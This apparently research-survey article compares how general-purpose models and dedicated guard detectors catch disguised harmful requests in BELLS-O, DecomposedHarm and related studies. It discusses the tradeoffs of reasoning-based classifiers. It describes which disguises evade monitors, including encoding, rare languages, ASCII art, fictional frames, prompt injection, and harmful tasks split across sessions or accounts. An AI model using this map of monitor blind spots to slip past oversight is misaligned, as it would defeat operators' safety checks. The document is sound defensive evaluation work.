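Users who expect a filter to catch a plain request can disguise it, and the detector must then work out the request's purpose. Different disguises take different steps to uncover, and a detector that handles one well can be nearly useless against another.

### Kinds of disguise

| What the detector has to do | How the disguise works |
|---|---|
| Decode the text | The user encodes the request, translates it into a rarely used language, breaks up its key words or draws its letters out of other characters |
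| Look past a frame | The request poses as a scene in a story, a thought experiment, a professional's task or an order from someone in authority |
| Find one request among many | The harmful question sits in a list of ordinary questions and answers |
| Infer what the text only implies | The writer insults or threatens without an insulting or threatening word, or uses a code word that only some readers know |
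| Connect separate requests | The user splits a harmful task into steps that look harmless one at a time |

Encoded text mainly tests whether the detector can decode it, because the decoded request is as plain as any other. Requests with a fictional or professional frame test judgement, since novelists and doctors do ask about poisons for honest reasons. Recognising implied harm often requires knowledge that isn't in the text. When a harmful task is split across messages, no single message need contain any harm, so a detector that reads one message at a time may miss it.

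### BELLS-O's jailbreak tests

The jailbreak part of BELLS-O covers codes, frames and hidden questions, but not implied harm or split tasks. Waibl and colleagues took 720 of their plain prompts, 620 harmful and 100 benign, and disguised each in nine ways. Eight of the disguises use a single technique. The ninth uses five kinds of psychological or fictional frame, which count as one disguise because a language model had to write a scenario for each prompt. The resulting set has 13 techniques and 6,406 prompts, excluding 74 translations that failed the quality check. Because every disguise starts from the same requests, the results for different techniques are directly comparable.

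The researchers added three more datasets. BET has 9,069 prompts, made by applying combinations of small alterations from a library of 148 to ten harmful requests and one benign one. They took another 2,210 prompts from WildJailbreak, a published dataset. In-the-Wild contains 1,364 jailbreaks that people had used in practice. Across the four datasets, 1,945 prompts are harmless requests inside a jailbreak template.

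They tested 14 general-purpose models and five dedicated detectors built to catch jailbreaks and prompt injections. The general-purpose models received the same one-sentence question about harmfulness as before, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. The table gives the median rates on the in-house prompts, in percent:

| Disguise | General-purpose: detection rate | General-purpose: false-positive rate | Dedicated: detection rate | Dedicated: false-positive rate |
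|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 91.4 | 2.1 | 54.7 | 43.0 |
| Rarely used language | 80.2 | 0.0 | 16.6 | 8.1 |
| Request inside code-like markup | 96.2 | 43.5 | 89.4 | 82.0 |
| Text drawn in characters | 10.1 | 0.5 | 43.1 | 44.0 |
| Key words broken up | 91.0 | 0.5 | 38.4 | 51.0 |
| Nonsense string added | 90.8 | 0.0 | 10.3 | 4.0 |
| Psychological or fictional frame | 85.9 | 16.8 | 70.5 | 70.0 |
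| Harmful question at the end of a list | 91.7 | 0.5 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Harmful question earlier in a list | 89.4 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

Most of these disguises hardly hinder a good general-purpose model. Excluding ASCII art, GPT-5.2 detected about 94% of the disguised harmful prompts on average, roughly the same as for plain requests. On encoded prompts, it caught 93.9% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the 100 benign ones, so it must have decoded them rather than flagged anything odd.

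Some models have large weaknesses that the group averages don't show. Mistral Large 3 detected 88.2% of harmful questions at the end of a list but only 32.4% of those followed by harmless questions. Most of the other general-purpose models did about equally well in both positions. In rarely used languages, detection rates ranged from 39.1% for Ministral 14B to 89.3% for GPT-5 nano. Operators with users in many countries would want to test detection in these languages separately.

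The jailbreak results come from a single run. Each false-positive rate in the table is based on about 100 benign prompts, so it could be off by as much as ten points.

### Recognising form and recognising purpose

Averaged over the datasets that contain harmless lookalikes, the median false-positive rate was 50.4% for the dedicated detectors and 14.2% for the general-purpose models. According to Waibl and colleagues, this is because dedicated detectors learn what attacks look like and so flag a jailbreak template whatever it contains, while general-purpose models respond more to what the user wants.

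The results for individual disguises support this explanation. The dedicated detectors had a median detection rate of 70.5% and a median false-positive rate of 70.0% on psychological and fictional frames, so as a group they reacted to the frame and hardly at all to the request inside it. Lists of ordinary questions do not look suspicious, and three of the five detectors, PIGuard and the two versions of Prompt Guard, caught less than 7% of the harmful questions hidden in them. Lakera Guard caught about 92% and LLM Guard about 52%, but they also flagged 41% to 64% of the lists that contained nothing harmful.

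A detection rate can be misleading on its own. Lakera Guard detected 95.3% of the jailbreaks, more than any other system, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless lookalikes. GPT-5.2 detected 90.5% of the jailbreaks and flagged 15.9% of the lookalikes.

The median of 50.4% is less reliable than it looks. It is the result of a single detector, LLM Guard, and the other four range from about 26% to 82%. A third of each detector's average comes from BET, whose 836 benign prompts all wrap the same sentence. Whether a flag on a harmless lookalike is an error also depends on the operator. BELLS-O labels prompts by purpose, so it counts a harmless question in a jailbreak template as benign, but a company that wants to know who is probing its chatbot might want that prompt flagged.

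General-purpose models also react to a prompt's form, though less often. Their median false-positive rate is 43.5% on benign requests inside code-like markup and at most 2.1% on every other disguise except the frames. Some of this markup contains orders to drop safety rules, so flagging it as harmful could be reasonable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 81% of the benign encoded prompts, but Anthropic's separate filter probably produced most of those flags, since BELLS-O counts the filter's blocks as verdicts.

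In BET, the general-purpose models had a median detection rate of 85.3% and a false-positive rate of 2.8% with one alteration. With three or more, they detected 88.5%, so the added alterations did not hide the harm any better, but the false-positive rate rose to 23.2%. Elaborate disguises seem to make these models more likely to flag content, whether or not it is harmful.

Dedicated detectors did better than general-purpose models on only one of the four jailbreak datasets, In-the-Wild, with a median detection rate of about 92% compared with 73%. The dataset has no benign prompts, so the results cannot show whether the detectors recognised harm or only familiar templates.

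When a general-purpose model misses a jailbreak, its internal states may still contain information about the prompt's harmful intent. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) describes a small neural network trained to classify WildJailbreak prompts from the internal states of Llama 3.1-8B, both by form (direct or disguised) and by intent (benign or harmful). For intent, it reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.98, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the network was trained on labelled WildJailbreak prompts, it is not a zero-shot detector and may have learned patterns specific to that dataset.

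### Whether stronger models detect more

If detecting misuse depends on general ability, as the 2025 BELLS study concluded, newer and larger models should catch more disguised requests. Waibl and colleagues tested this on six pairs of models from the same developer. The table shows how the newer or larger model differs from the other, in percentage points. The last column subtracts the change in the false-positive rate from the change in the detection rate, so flagging more requests at random does not improve the result.

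| Newer or larger model | Compared with | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | −4.1 | −3.4 | −0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +2.0 | −11.0 | +13.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | +18.5 | +3.6 | +14.9 |
| Ministral 14B | Ministral 3B | −6.3 | −19.6 | +13.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano | −7.0 | −10.5 | +3.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Ministral 14B | 0.0 | −3.6 | +3.6 |

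In five of the six pairs, the stronger model raised fewer false alarms, and in three of those five it also caught fewer jailbreaks. Only gpt-oss-120b caught far more than the smaller model in its pair. Waibl and colleagues conclude that, within a model family, more capable models raise fewer false alarms but don't miss fewer jailbreaks.

The net changes suggest a somewhat more favorable reading. A model that flags fewer prompts, both harmful and harmless, may only have become more lenient, as if its threshold had been raised. GPT-5.4 fits that description, because its losses in detection nearly cancel out its gains from fewer false alarms. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Ministral 14B separate harmful from harmless prompts much better than the models they are paired with, almost entirely because they raise fewer false alarms. Harmful prompts are rare on a live service, so an operator will usually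 prefer fewer false alarms to a few more points of detection.

The exception is partly due to scoring. The smaller gpt-oss model gave no readable verdict on about 5,100 of the 19,049 jailbreak prompts, which the main analysis leaves out. When the researchers counted written refusals as flags, gpt-oss-120b was still clearly better, but the gap in detection shrank from 18.5 to 11.1 points and the difference in false-positive rates was no longer significant.

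A model's general ability also does not predict how well it detects a particular disguise. GPT-5 mini detected 29.0% of the encoded prompts, while the smaller GPT-5 nano detected 93.6%. The paper does not explain this gap. Differences between developers are larger than most differences within a family, and the best Anthropic and Mistral models scored 13 to 16 points below GPT-5.2. Claude's lower score may be partly due to the short instruction, which had already reduced its accuracy on plain requests. The researchers did not test a longer instruction on jailbreaks.

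### Text drawn in characters

General-purpose models largely fail to detect harmful requests written in ASCII art, in which letters are drawn out of other characters. Their median detection rate was 10.1%. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 44.4%, with a false-positive rate of 33.3%.

Two dedicated detectors, PIGuard and LLM Guard, flagged 90% and 100% of the harmful drawings, but they also flagged 88% and 100% of the harmless ones. They detected that the text was a drawing, which is useful only to an operator who is willing to block every such message.

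A language model reads tokens in sequence, while the shape of a drawn letter is spread over several lines, which probably explains much of the failure. BELLS-O does not test this explanation, or whether a chatbot would understand the drawing and answer the request. If the chatbot can't read the request either, missing it does little damage. The risk is greatest when a small, cheap detector screens prompts for a more capable model.

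### Prompt injection

Dedicated detectors lead on prompt injections. Waibl and colleagues used two public datasets with 2,228 prompts in total. The rates are again in percent:

| Detector | deepset: detection rate | deepset: false-positive rate | Malignant: detection rate | Malignant: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard (dedicated) | 91.6 | 16.0 | 99.5 | 12.8 |
| PIGuard (dedicated) | 85.2 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 0.6 |
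| gpt-oss-120b (general-purpose) | 44.5 | 3.6 | 93.9 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (general-purpose) | 36.5 | 3.5 | 96.0 | 1.2 |

PIGuard is the most convincing of the four because it combines high detection with almost no false positives. But the same detector had a false-positive rate of 58.5% on harmless lookalikes in jailbreak templates, so this success does not extend to jailbreaks.

Nearly all of the gap comes from the deepset data, where injections often ask for something that would do little harm. The general-purpose models had to say whether a prompt was harmful, so a model was marked wrong if it answered "not harmful" to an injection that took over a chatbot to make it do something trivial and not especially harmful. Attention to a prompt's purpose helps on the jailbreak datasets, but the deepset labels depend on its form. The researchers acknowledge that an instruction written for injections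 might narrow the gap, but they did not try one.

A later experiment shows that a detector's performance can depend heavily on the question it is asked. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) studied AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web browsers. They took recorded runs in which a tool had returned text with a malicious instruction, then had Gemma 4, an open model from Google, continue each run. It either obeyed the instruction or ignored it. They also used Gemma 4 as the zero-shot detector. Its AUC was 0.52, about the same as random guessing, when they asked it to judge the intent of the tasks in the conversation, but 0.985 when they asked it to rate only what the agent had just done.

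Both the harmful and the harmless runs in this experiment contained the injected text, so spotting the injection would not have helped a detector tell them apart. The result shows that the same model can go from useless to nearly perfect when the question fits the task. Because this experiment had a different aim from BELLS-O's, it doesn't show that a better question would help general-purpose models on the deepset data.

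### Implied and coded harm

A comment can be cruel without using cruel words, for example by praising a stranger for being surprisingly clever, given where they come from. A group can also use coded language, giving an ordinary word or symbol a second meaning that moderators can recognise only if they know the code.

Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023), in *Watch Your Language*, report that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often missed implicit toxicity. They tested the models on 10,000 comments, half of them toxic. All three did better than the commercial toxicity classifiers of the time, and GPT-3.5 had the most balanced results, with an accuracy of 74%. Gains from one model to the next were marginal.

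Missing context was part of the problem. In a case study of a large news forum, Kumar and colleagues examined comments that human moderators had removed and GPT-3.5 would have kept. In 54% of these cases, the decision depended on context that the model had not received. A reply that says "you people never learn" may be harmless banter or an ethnic insult, depending on the comment above it, and even a more capable model couldn't tell which without seeing that comment.

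These models are several generations old. BELLS-O offers newer but indirect evidence in its hate-speech category, which consists mainly of statements. One accuses wheelchair users of exaggerating their disability for sympathy. It contains no slur, so the reader has to recognise the prejudice in the claim itself. Detectors of both types averaged 73.3% on this category, against 90.5% on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Among general-purpose models, gpt-oss-120b detected 74.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 81.6% and Ministral 3B 91.0%.

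The low average may reflect disagreement over what counts as hate more than difficulty with implied meaning. Waibl and colleagues also kept only prompts with clearly visible intent, which excludes the hardest cases of implied hate. None of their 13 techniques uses coded language. Their results on encoded text don't show whether models can detect coded language, because base64 follows a public rule that a model can learn once, while a group can change its code words as soon as outsiders understand them.

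### Harmful tasks split into harmless steps

Someone who wants to deceive a company's staff could ask an AI agent for a list of employees, then for a message in the style of the IT department, and later for a login page. Each request has ordinary uses. In a decomposition attack, the user divides a harmful task in this way. Pramod and colleagues define it for a harmful goal $h$ and requests $q_1, \dots, q_k$:

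$$\{q_1, \dots, q_k\} \models h \quad \text{and} \quad q_i \nvDash h \text{ for every } i$$

A harmful goal can be split into several requests, none of which is enough to achieve it alone. Splitting works well against a chatbot's own refusals. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* reports that GPT-4o refused 50% of a set of harmful agent tasks when they were given whole and 10% when they were split.

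*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* proposes a zero-shot detector that reads cumulatively. After each new request, the detector receives the whole sequence so far and judges it as one text:

$$f(q_1),\quad f(q_1, q_2),\quad \dots,\quad f(q_1, \dots, q_k)$$

The system stops the agent at the first harmful verdict. In the company example, the list of employees passes, and the message probably passes too. Once the user asks for a login page, the three requests together suggest a plan to steal passwords.

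The researchers tested the method on DecomposedHarm, their collection of 4,634 tasks for agents, image generators and chatbots. Without a monitor, the split tasks succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. The best monitor, a small model with a carefully engineered prompt, had a defence rate of 93%, and the researchers call guarding against such attacks "surprisingly easy". This monitor did better than Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini, with 90% lower costs and 50% lower latency.

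Cumulative reading increases the number of chances for a false alarm. Suppose that a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and makes independent errors. Over a harmless conversation of seven requests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^7 \approx 6.8\%$$

The real figure should be lower, because each check rereads most of the previous text, so the errors are not independent. But an operator cannot do much with a defence rate without knowing the false-positive rate for whole conversations.

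### Prompt wording, model type and history

A small prompted model beat o3-mini, but it is unclear from the headline comparison whether o3-mini received the same engineered prompt and the same history. We therefore can't tell whether the wording or the type of model made the difference, or conclude that reasoning models are poor at this task.

Pramod and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they kept the detector fixed and varied what it read and what they asked. They took the 582 harmful and 583 benign agent tasks from DecomposedHarm, which have three to thirteen requests each, and had Gemma 4 play the agent and simulate its tools. Gemma 4 then served as the detector, with a false-positive rate of at most 10% per conversation:

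| What Gemma 4 read and judged | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's current message; judges the action | 78.4% |
| The whole conversation so far; judges the current action | 94.3% |
| The whole conversation so far; judges the tasks together | 95.6% |
| User and tool messages so far; judges the probability of a harmful goal | 94.4% |
| The same, with an instruction to think step by step | 94.9% |

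Adding the earlier messages raised this detector's detection rate by about 16 points when the question about the agent's action stayed the same. With those messages included, changing the question moved the rate by little more than a point. The experiment doesn't explain o3-mini's score, but it is a reason to check what o3-mini was allowed to read before blaming the model.

The instruction to think step by step added half a point. This is weak evidence that reasoning does not help, because all the prompted detectors wrote a few sentences before giving a score even without the instruction.

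*Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* reports less encouraging results for prompting. In its test with 50 agent tasks, general-purpose models reached up to 86% accuracy, and neither basic prompt engineering nor combining several models reliably helped. More capable models were not necessarily better monitors. Inserting unrelated harmless steps to hide the pattern made accuracy much worse, whereas the DecomposedHarm study reports that its monitor remained robust to such insertions. The two studies used different prompts and tasks, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

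A false-positive rate of 10% would also be difficult to manage in practice. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful and the detector caught 94.3% of those, fewer than one in a hundred of its flags would be correct.

### Flags that come too early

Pramod and colleagues also measured when the detector raises its first flag. In each harmful conversation, they marked a window that starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when the overall goal is completed. The detector that judged all the tasks together had a detection rate of 95.6%, but at best it raised its first flag inside the window in only 16.6% of harmful conversations. Judging the agent's current action raised that share to 43.3%, and the best method reached 49.5%. Almost all badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

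An early flag may still be correct, because the user in these conversations was pursuing a harmful goal and most operators would rather stop an attack before it does damage. The detector that judged the tasks together often flagged the user's request just before the agent agreed to it, which the metric counts as too early. The edges of the window are also uncertain. A language model marked where the window begins, and when two models labelled the same 40 conversations, they chose the same message only 67.5% of the time.

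A further test gives better evidence of excessive suspicion. The researchers copied the harmful conversations up to the point where the agent would first have done something harmful, and had it refuse instead. Detectors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations on most models. The detector that judged the tasks together gave the refusal a suspicion score of 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10 on nearly every model. It was responding to the message's harmful subject, even though the message declined to help. An operator who used such a detector to interrupt agents would often stop ones that were already behaving properly.

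The conversations are synthetic, and Gemma 4 wrote both sides of the agent's work. Using Gemma 4 as the detector too could have made the task easier, as related models may have done in BELLS-O. The researchers therefore repeated their main tests with eight other models.

### Steps spread over sessions and accounts

Cumulative reading doesn't work when the history is missing. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) gave seven agents harmful tasks either whole or as separate steps, and cleared the conversation after every step. Users can do the same by opening a new chat for each step. A detector that receives only the current chat then gets a single request that looks harmless, and no prompt can restore the earlier ones.

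An operator can keep records across chats and accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) proposes monitors that analyze groups of users, and reports that they detect attacks spread over several accounts better than monitors that read one transcript at a time. They also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same attack on different accounts. The advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew very large, because of the same rarity of harm that lowers precision for single prompts. Linking accounts also means examining the activity of many innocent users.

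### Direct tests of o3

Few studies seem to have tested o3 directly as a zero-shot detector of disguised prompts, and none of the comparisons above does so. The closest result is for o3-mini, a smaller model, on split tasks, which are only one kind of disguise. Waibl and colleagues kept reasoning to a minimum because it adds cost and delay, although they accept that it may improve classification.

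Their results do indicate where a reasoning model could do better. Most general-purpose models already decode common encodings without much reasoning, so more reasoning would probably add little there. Detection could improve most on text drawn as ASCII art. When a harmless request is wrapped in code-like markup, the model would need to disregard the template and recognize that the request is harmless. Longer reasoning could help with this, but it could just as easily lead the model to flag the request because the template looks suspicious.

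## Experiments that switch reasoning on and off

To find out whether reasoning improves a detector, researchers can have one model label the same items with and without intermediate reasoning steps. The model's size, training data and safety training stay the same, so any difference in the labels must come from the steps or from whatever the researchers did to add or remove them. Comparing o3 with GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models also differ in training data and safety training, and probably in size. Any of these differences could explain why one catches more disguised requests.

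There are four common ways to switch reasoning on or off, and each can change something else as well:

| How researchers switch reasoning | What else may change |
|---|---|
| They ask an ordinary model to reason before its verdict | The longer instruction may add new criteria |
| They make a reasoning model skip its reasoning | The model works in a way its training did not emphasise |
| They train two copies of one model, one on reasoning and labels, the other on labels alone | The copies learn from different texts |
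| They change a reasoning model's effort setting | The lowest setting may leave some reasoning in place |

### Detection at strict false-positive limits

The most detailed paired test is *Reasoning's Razor*, an Apple study of eight models as zero-shot detectors. Five are ordinary models: Llama 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The other three are reasoning models, namely QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The researchers also fine-tuned the larger Llama into a guard model, using labelled examples that included written reasoning.

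Four of the nine safety test sets contain prompts (ToxicChat, OpenAI's moderation set, AegisSafetyTest and the WildGuardTest prompts). The other five contain responses (HarmBench, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, and the XSTest and WildGuardTest responses).

The researchers made ordinary models reason by asking for reasoning in the instruction. They turned reasoning off in reasoning models by starting the output with an empty pair of the tags that normally enclose the reasoning, so the model went straight to the verdict. In both modes, they then supplied the opening of the answer, up to the label, and computed the score from the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe", so every input got a verdict.

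The conflict is clearest in the fine-tuned guard model. Its accuracy was 80.6% with reasoning and 76.9% without. But when the researchers raised the threshold until at most 1% of harmless items were flagged, the model detected 13.8% of harmful items with reasoning and 40.0% without. At this limit, it detected more without reasoning on all nine test sets. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the gap narrowed to 46.0% with reasoning and 62.6% without. At the default threshold of 0.5, the model wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless items with reasoning, so its higher accuracy came with far more false alarms than a strict limit allows.

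The zero-shot detectors showed the same conflict, though less evenly. The table gives averages over the nine sets, weighted by size, in percent:

| Model | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without | Detection at 1% false positives, with reasoning | Detection at 1% false positives, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 65.8 | 54.5 | 3.5 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.7 | 80.0 | 29.5 | 31.8 |
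| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9 | 78.6 | 21.7 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 81.9 | 79.4 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.8 | 80.5 | 24.1 | 36.1 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | 80.6 | 80.4 | 8.1 | 31.7 |
| K2-Think (reasoning model) | 82.4 | 81.7 | 16.1 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen version (reasoning model) | 80.2 | 81.9 | 22.3 | 39.9 |

At the 1% limit, reasoning lowered the detection rate of every model. The three reasoning models lost 18 to 24 points, while Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B lost only about two.

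The gains in accuracy are less impressive than the paper's summary suggests. Reasoning raised accuracy in six of the eight models, but only the smallest Llama gained more than 2.5 points. Gains were larger in the paper's other task, hallucination detection, where the model checks whether an answer agrees with a source text. QwQ-32B's accuracy on that task rose from 81.4% to 85.8%. Comparing an answer with a document may benefit more from intermediate steps than recognising a harmful request does.

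Reasoning helped in only two of the 27 results for the reasoning models, both with K2-Think. The model did slightly better with reasoning on XSTest. On AegisSafetyTest, it detected 40.9% of the harmful prompts with reasoning and 28.4% without, at the 1% limit. AegisSafetyTest has only 359 prompts, so that limit allows at most three wrong flags, and a few prompts can decide the result.

### Why confident errors lower the detection rate

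A detector that answers directly often gives a doubtful item a middling score. If it reasons first, it writes several sentences that lead to a conclusion. The verdict only has to match that conclusion, so its probability is close to 1 even when the conclusion is wrong. *Reasoning's Razor* calls this polarisation. With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned model's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, while many of its direct scores were between 0.3 and 0.7.

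For example, suppose two detectors score the same 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless items. The reasoning detector gives 90 harmful and 30 harmless items a score of exactly 0.99, and everything else a score near zero. The direct detector scores 80 harmful and 60 harmless items above 0.5, including 50 harmful and 10 harmless items above 0.8.

| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | 90 | 80 |
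| Harmless items flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | 30 | 60 |
| Accuracy | (90 + 970) / 1,100 = 96.4% | (80 + 940) / 1,100 = 92.7% |
| Detection rate at a false-positive rate of at most 1% | 0% | 50% |

A 1% limit on false positives allows ten wrong flags. The direct detector meets this limit at a threshold of 0.8 and still catches half of the harmful items. No threshold works for the reasoning detector, because its wrong flags have the same score as its correct ones. At a threshold of 0.99 or below it flags 30 harmless items, and above 0.99 it flags nothing.

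The choice of detector depends on the false-positive rate an operator can accept. If that limit were 3%, the operator should choose the reasoning detector, which would catch 90 harmful items while the direct one would catch fewer than 80. Real scores are rarely all tied, so detection usually falls without reaching zero, although the fine-tuned model detected 0% on HarmBench and XSTest at the 1% limit.

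The researchers tracked how polarisation develops by cutting the reasoning off after each token and reading the score at that point. The model gave one harmless ToxicChat prompt a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start and 99% at the end. The average score over many false positives also rose steadily. Selection weakens this evidence, because the researchers chose items that the model ended up flagging, and those had to finish above 0.5. But it does not explain why the scores came so close to 1.

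Reasoning also corrects many errors. Llama 3 8B wrongly flagged 1,095 harmless items without reasoning. When it reasoned, it cleared 705 of these but wrongly flagged 63 others, reducing false alarms to 453. Its accuracy still fell, so it must have missed more of the harmful items, which means that for this model reasoning worked partly like a higher threshold for flagging content.

Detection with reasoning can outperform detection without it even under a strict limit on false positives, if reasoning makes them rare enough. On CovidQA, one of the hallucination test sets, QwQ-32B with reasoning had a false-positive rate of 2.4% at the default threshold. When the rate was limited to 1%, the model detected 70.6% of the hallucinations with reasoning and 26.6% without. A stronger model such as o3 might achieve something similar on harmful content, but the Apple study did not test any of OpenAI's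 models.

Wrong labels in the test sets may also exaggerate the problem. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) had three annotators recheck the items on which their guard model disagreed with the published label. After the corrections, the F1 score of the model's largest version on prompts rose from 81.1% to 89.9%. The annotators saw the model's explanations, which could have swayed them, so the true share of wrong labels is uncertain. But if 1% of the items labelled harmless are really harmful, a detector that confidently flags them reaches the 1% false-positive limit through correct flags alone. Both modes are scored against the same labels, so wrong labels can't easily explain the gap between them, but they are a reason not to take a figure such as QwQ-32B's 8.1% literally.

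### Combining scores and stating confidence in words

The Apple researchers' main remedy is to run the detector in both modes and average the two scores. In the example above, this would separate the items tied at 0.99 with reasoning. One with a direct score of 0.9 would average 0.945, while one with a direct score of 0.2 would average 0.595. An item that scores 0.01 with reasoning can't average more than 0.505. Averaging therefore keeps most of the decisions made with reasoning and uses the direct scores to order the flagged items.

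On the safety sets, averaging recovered most of the detection rate that reasoning had lost. Qwen2.5 14B reached an accuracy of 81.8%, almost the same as with reasoning alone, and detected 33.9% at the 1% limit, slightly more than in either mode alone. Qwen2.5 32B detected 33.0% with averaging, still less than the 36.1% it detected with direct answers. An operator who only needs to meet a strict limit may therefore gain nothing from adding reasoning.

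The researchers also told the models to answer "unsafe" only if they were sufficiently certain. With reasoning on, requiring 90% certainty raised QwQ-32B's detection rate on ToxicChat at the 1% limit from 21.5% to 40.1%, and K2-Think's from 35.9% to 55.0%. Results for direct answers changed less and remained better overall.

Another way to get a score is to ask the model for its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. This would be convenient when a provider does not release token probabilities, but it worked badly. The table shows QwQ-32B's average detection rate at the 1% limit, in percent:

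| Source of the score | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 16.8 | 30.6 |
| Confidence stated in words | 15.5 | 10.0 |

On BeaverTails, HarmBench and SafeRLHF, stated confidence gave a detection rate of zero both with and without reasoning. The two kinds of score ranked items similarly overall, but the model stated only a few distinct confidence values, so many items tied, as in the example with 0.99. With reasoning, stated confidence was only slightly worse than token probabilities, because the token probabilities had already lost most of their detail.

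QwQ-32B's 16.8% is also about twice the 8.1% it scored in the main test, which used the same items and also relied on token probabilities. The prompt for the 16.8% result differed in that it also asked for a confidence score, so how much reasoning hurts performance depends partly on the wording of the prompt.

### GPT-4 and GPT-4o with step-by-step prompts

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o with and without a chain-of-thought prompt, an instruction to work through the item step by step. They report average F1 scores over six sets of prompts and five sets of responses, in percent:

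| Model | Prompts: direct | Prompts: step by step | Responses: direct | Responses: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.6 | 76.9 | 71.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 78.0 | 69.4 | 74.5 |

GPT-4 gained almost nothing, while GPT-4o gained eight points on prompts and five on responses. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 62.3% to 76.8% on OpenAI's moderation set and from 64.5% to 73.4% on ToxicChat, but fell from 82.3% to 82.0% on HarmBench's prompts.

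Refusals make these gains hard to interpret. GPT-4o refused to process 36.8% of the items on average, and GPT-4 refused 24.8%. Liu and colleagues counted every refusal as a harmful verdict. If the step-by-step prompt made GPT-4o refuse less often, its F1 could have risen even if its judgement had not improved. The effect would be large on ToxicChat, where only about 7% of the prompts are harmful and most refusals would therefore be false alarms. Liu and colleagues report one refusal rate per model, not one per prompt style, so their results don't show whether this happened.

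The same study shows how misleading an unpaired comparison can be. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 69.4% on prompts, well below GPT-4o with a step-by-step prompt. This low score is poor evidence about reasoning, because o1-preview also refused about 40% of the items and its cost limited the researchers to a small sample.

F1 also doesn't show the problem the Apple study found, because it measures performance at a single threshold. Liu and colleagues don't report how many harmful items GPT-4 or GPT-4o would detect at a false-positive rate of 1%.

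### Trained guard models with the reasoning removed

GuardReasoner is a family of guard models that write their reasoning before giving a verdict. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o about 127,000 labelled examples, had it write reasoning that led to the known labels, and trained Llama models on the result. The largest version had an average F1 of 84.1% over three tasks (classifying prompts, classifying responses and recognising refusals), compared with 78.6% for GPT-4o with a step-by-step prompt.

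The researchers credit much of this to reasoning. In their comparison with a 1-billion-parameter Llama, training on labels alone gave 74.7%, and training on reasoning and labels gave 81.0%. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) repeated this comparison under tighter control, training the same Llama model on the same examples for one epoch (a single pass through the data) and changing only whether the text to be learned included the reasoning. Averaged over three runs each, the F1 was 81.35% with reasoning and 81.42% without.

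Na's label-only version scored almost seven points higher than the one trained by Liu and colleagues, so much of the advantage they attributed to reasoning may have come from a weak baseline. With T5, an older and smaller model, reasoning lowered the score by seven points, but Na attributes this partly to how that type of model generates text.

Na then trained LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters that outputs only labels. It scored 82.9%, against 82.1% for the smallest GuardReasoner, and used about a hundredth of the computation. LeanGuard has a newer base model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. It does show that a guard model can do well on these test sets without reasoning.

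One possible explanation is that the guard models' verdicts are effectively fixed before the models write their reasoning. When Na had a reasoning guard write its reasoning again for the same input, the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs. Reasoning could still be useful, since a valid argument should also lead to the same verdict every time. But together with the equal scores, this result suggests that the reasoning mostly explains a verdict already reached. Na acknowledges that the test sets may be too easy for reasoning to improve the scores.

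A later paper extends the question to guard models that can also read images. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, compared a label-only model called ResponseGuard with a reasoning version of GuardReasoner for images and text. The table gives average F1 scores in percent:

| Test items | ResponseGuard, labels only | GuardReasoner-VL, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Text responses | 79.7 | 78.8 |
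| All responses, including those about images | 77.3 | 76.6 |
| Text prompts | 77.8 | 78.7 |
| All prompts, including images | 75.9 | 78.7 |

The label-only model did slightly better than the reasoning guard on responses and worse on prompts, with most of the gap on images. It took 68 milliseconds per verdict, compared with about ten seconds for the reasoning guard. The two models differ in their base models and training methods, so Na does not present this as a controlled test of reasoning.

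ResponseGuard is fast enough to check a chatbot's answer after each sentence. Na reports that it interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers before they were complete, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. That false-positive rate would be unacceptable on most services, so its speed is useful only with a much stricter threshold for interrupting.

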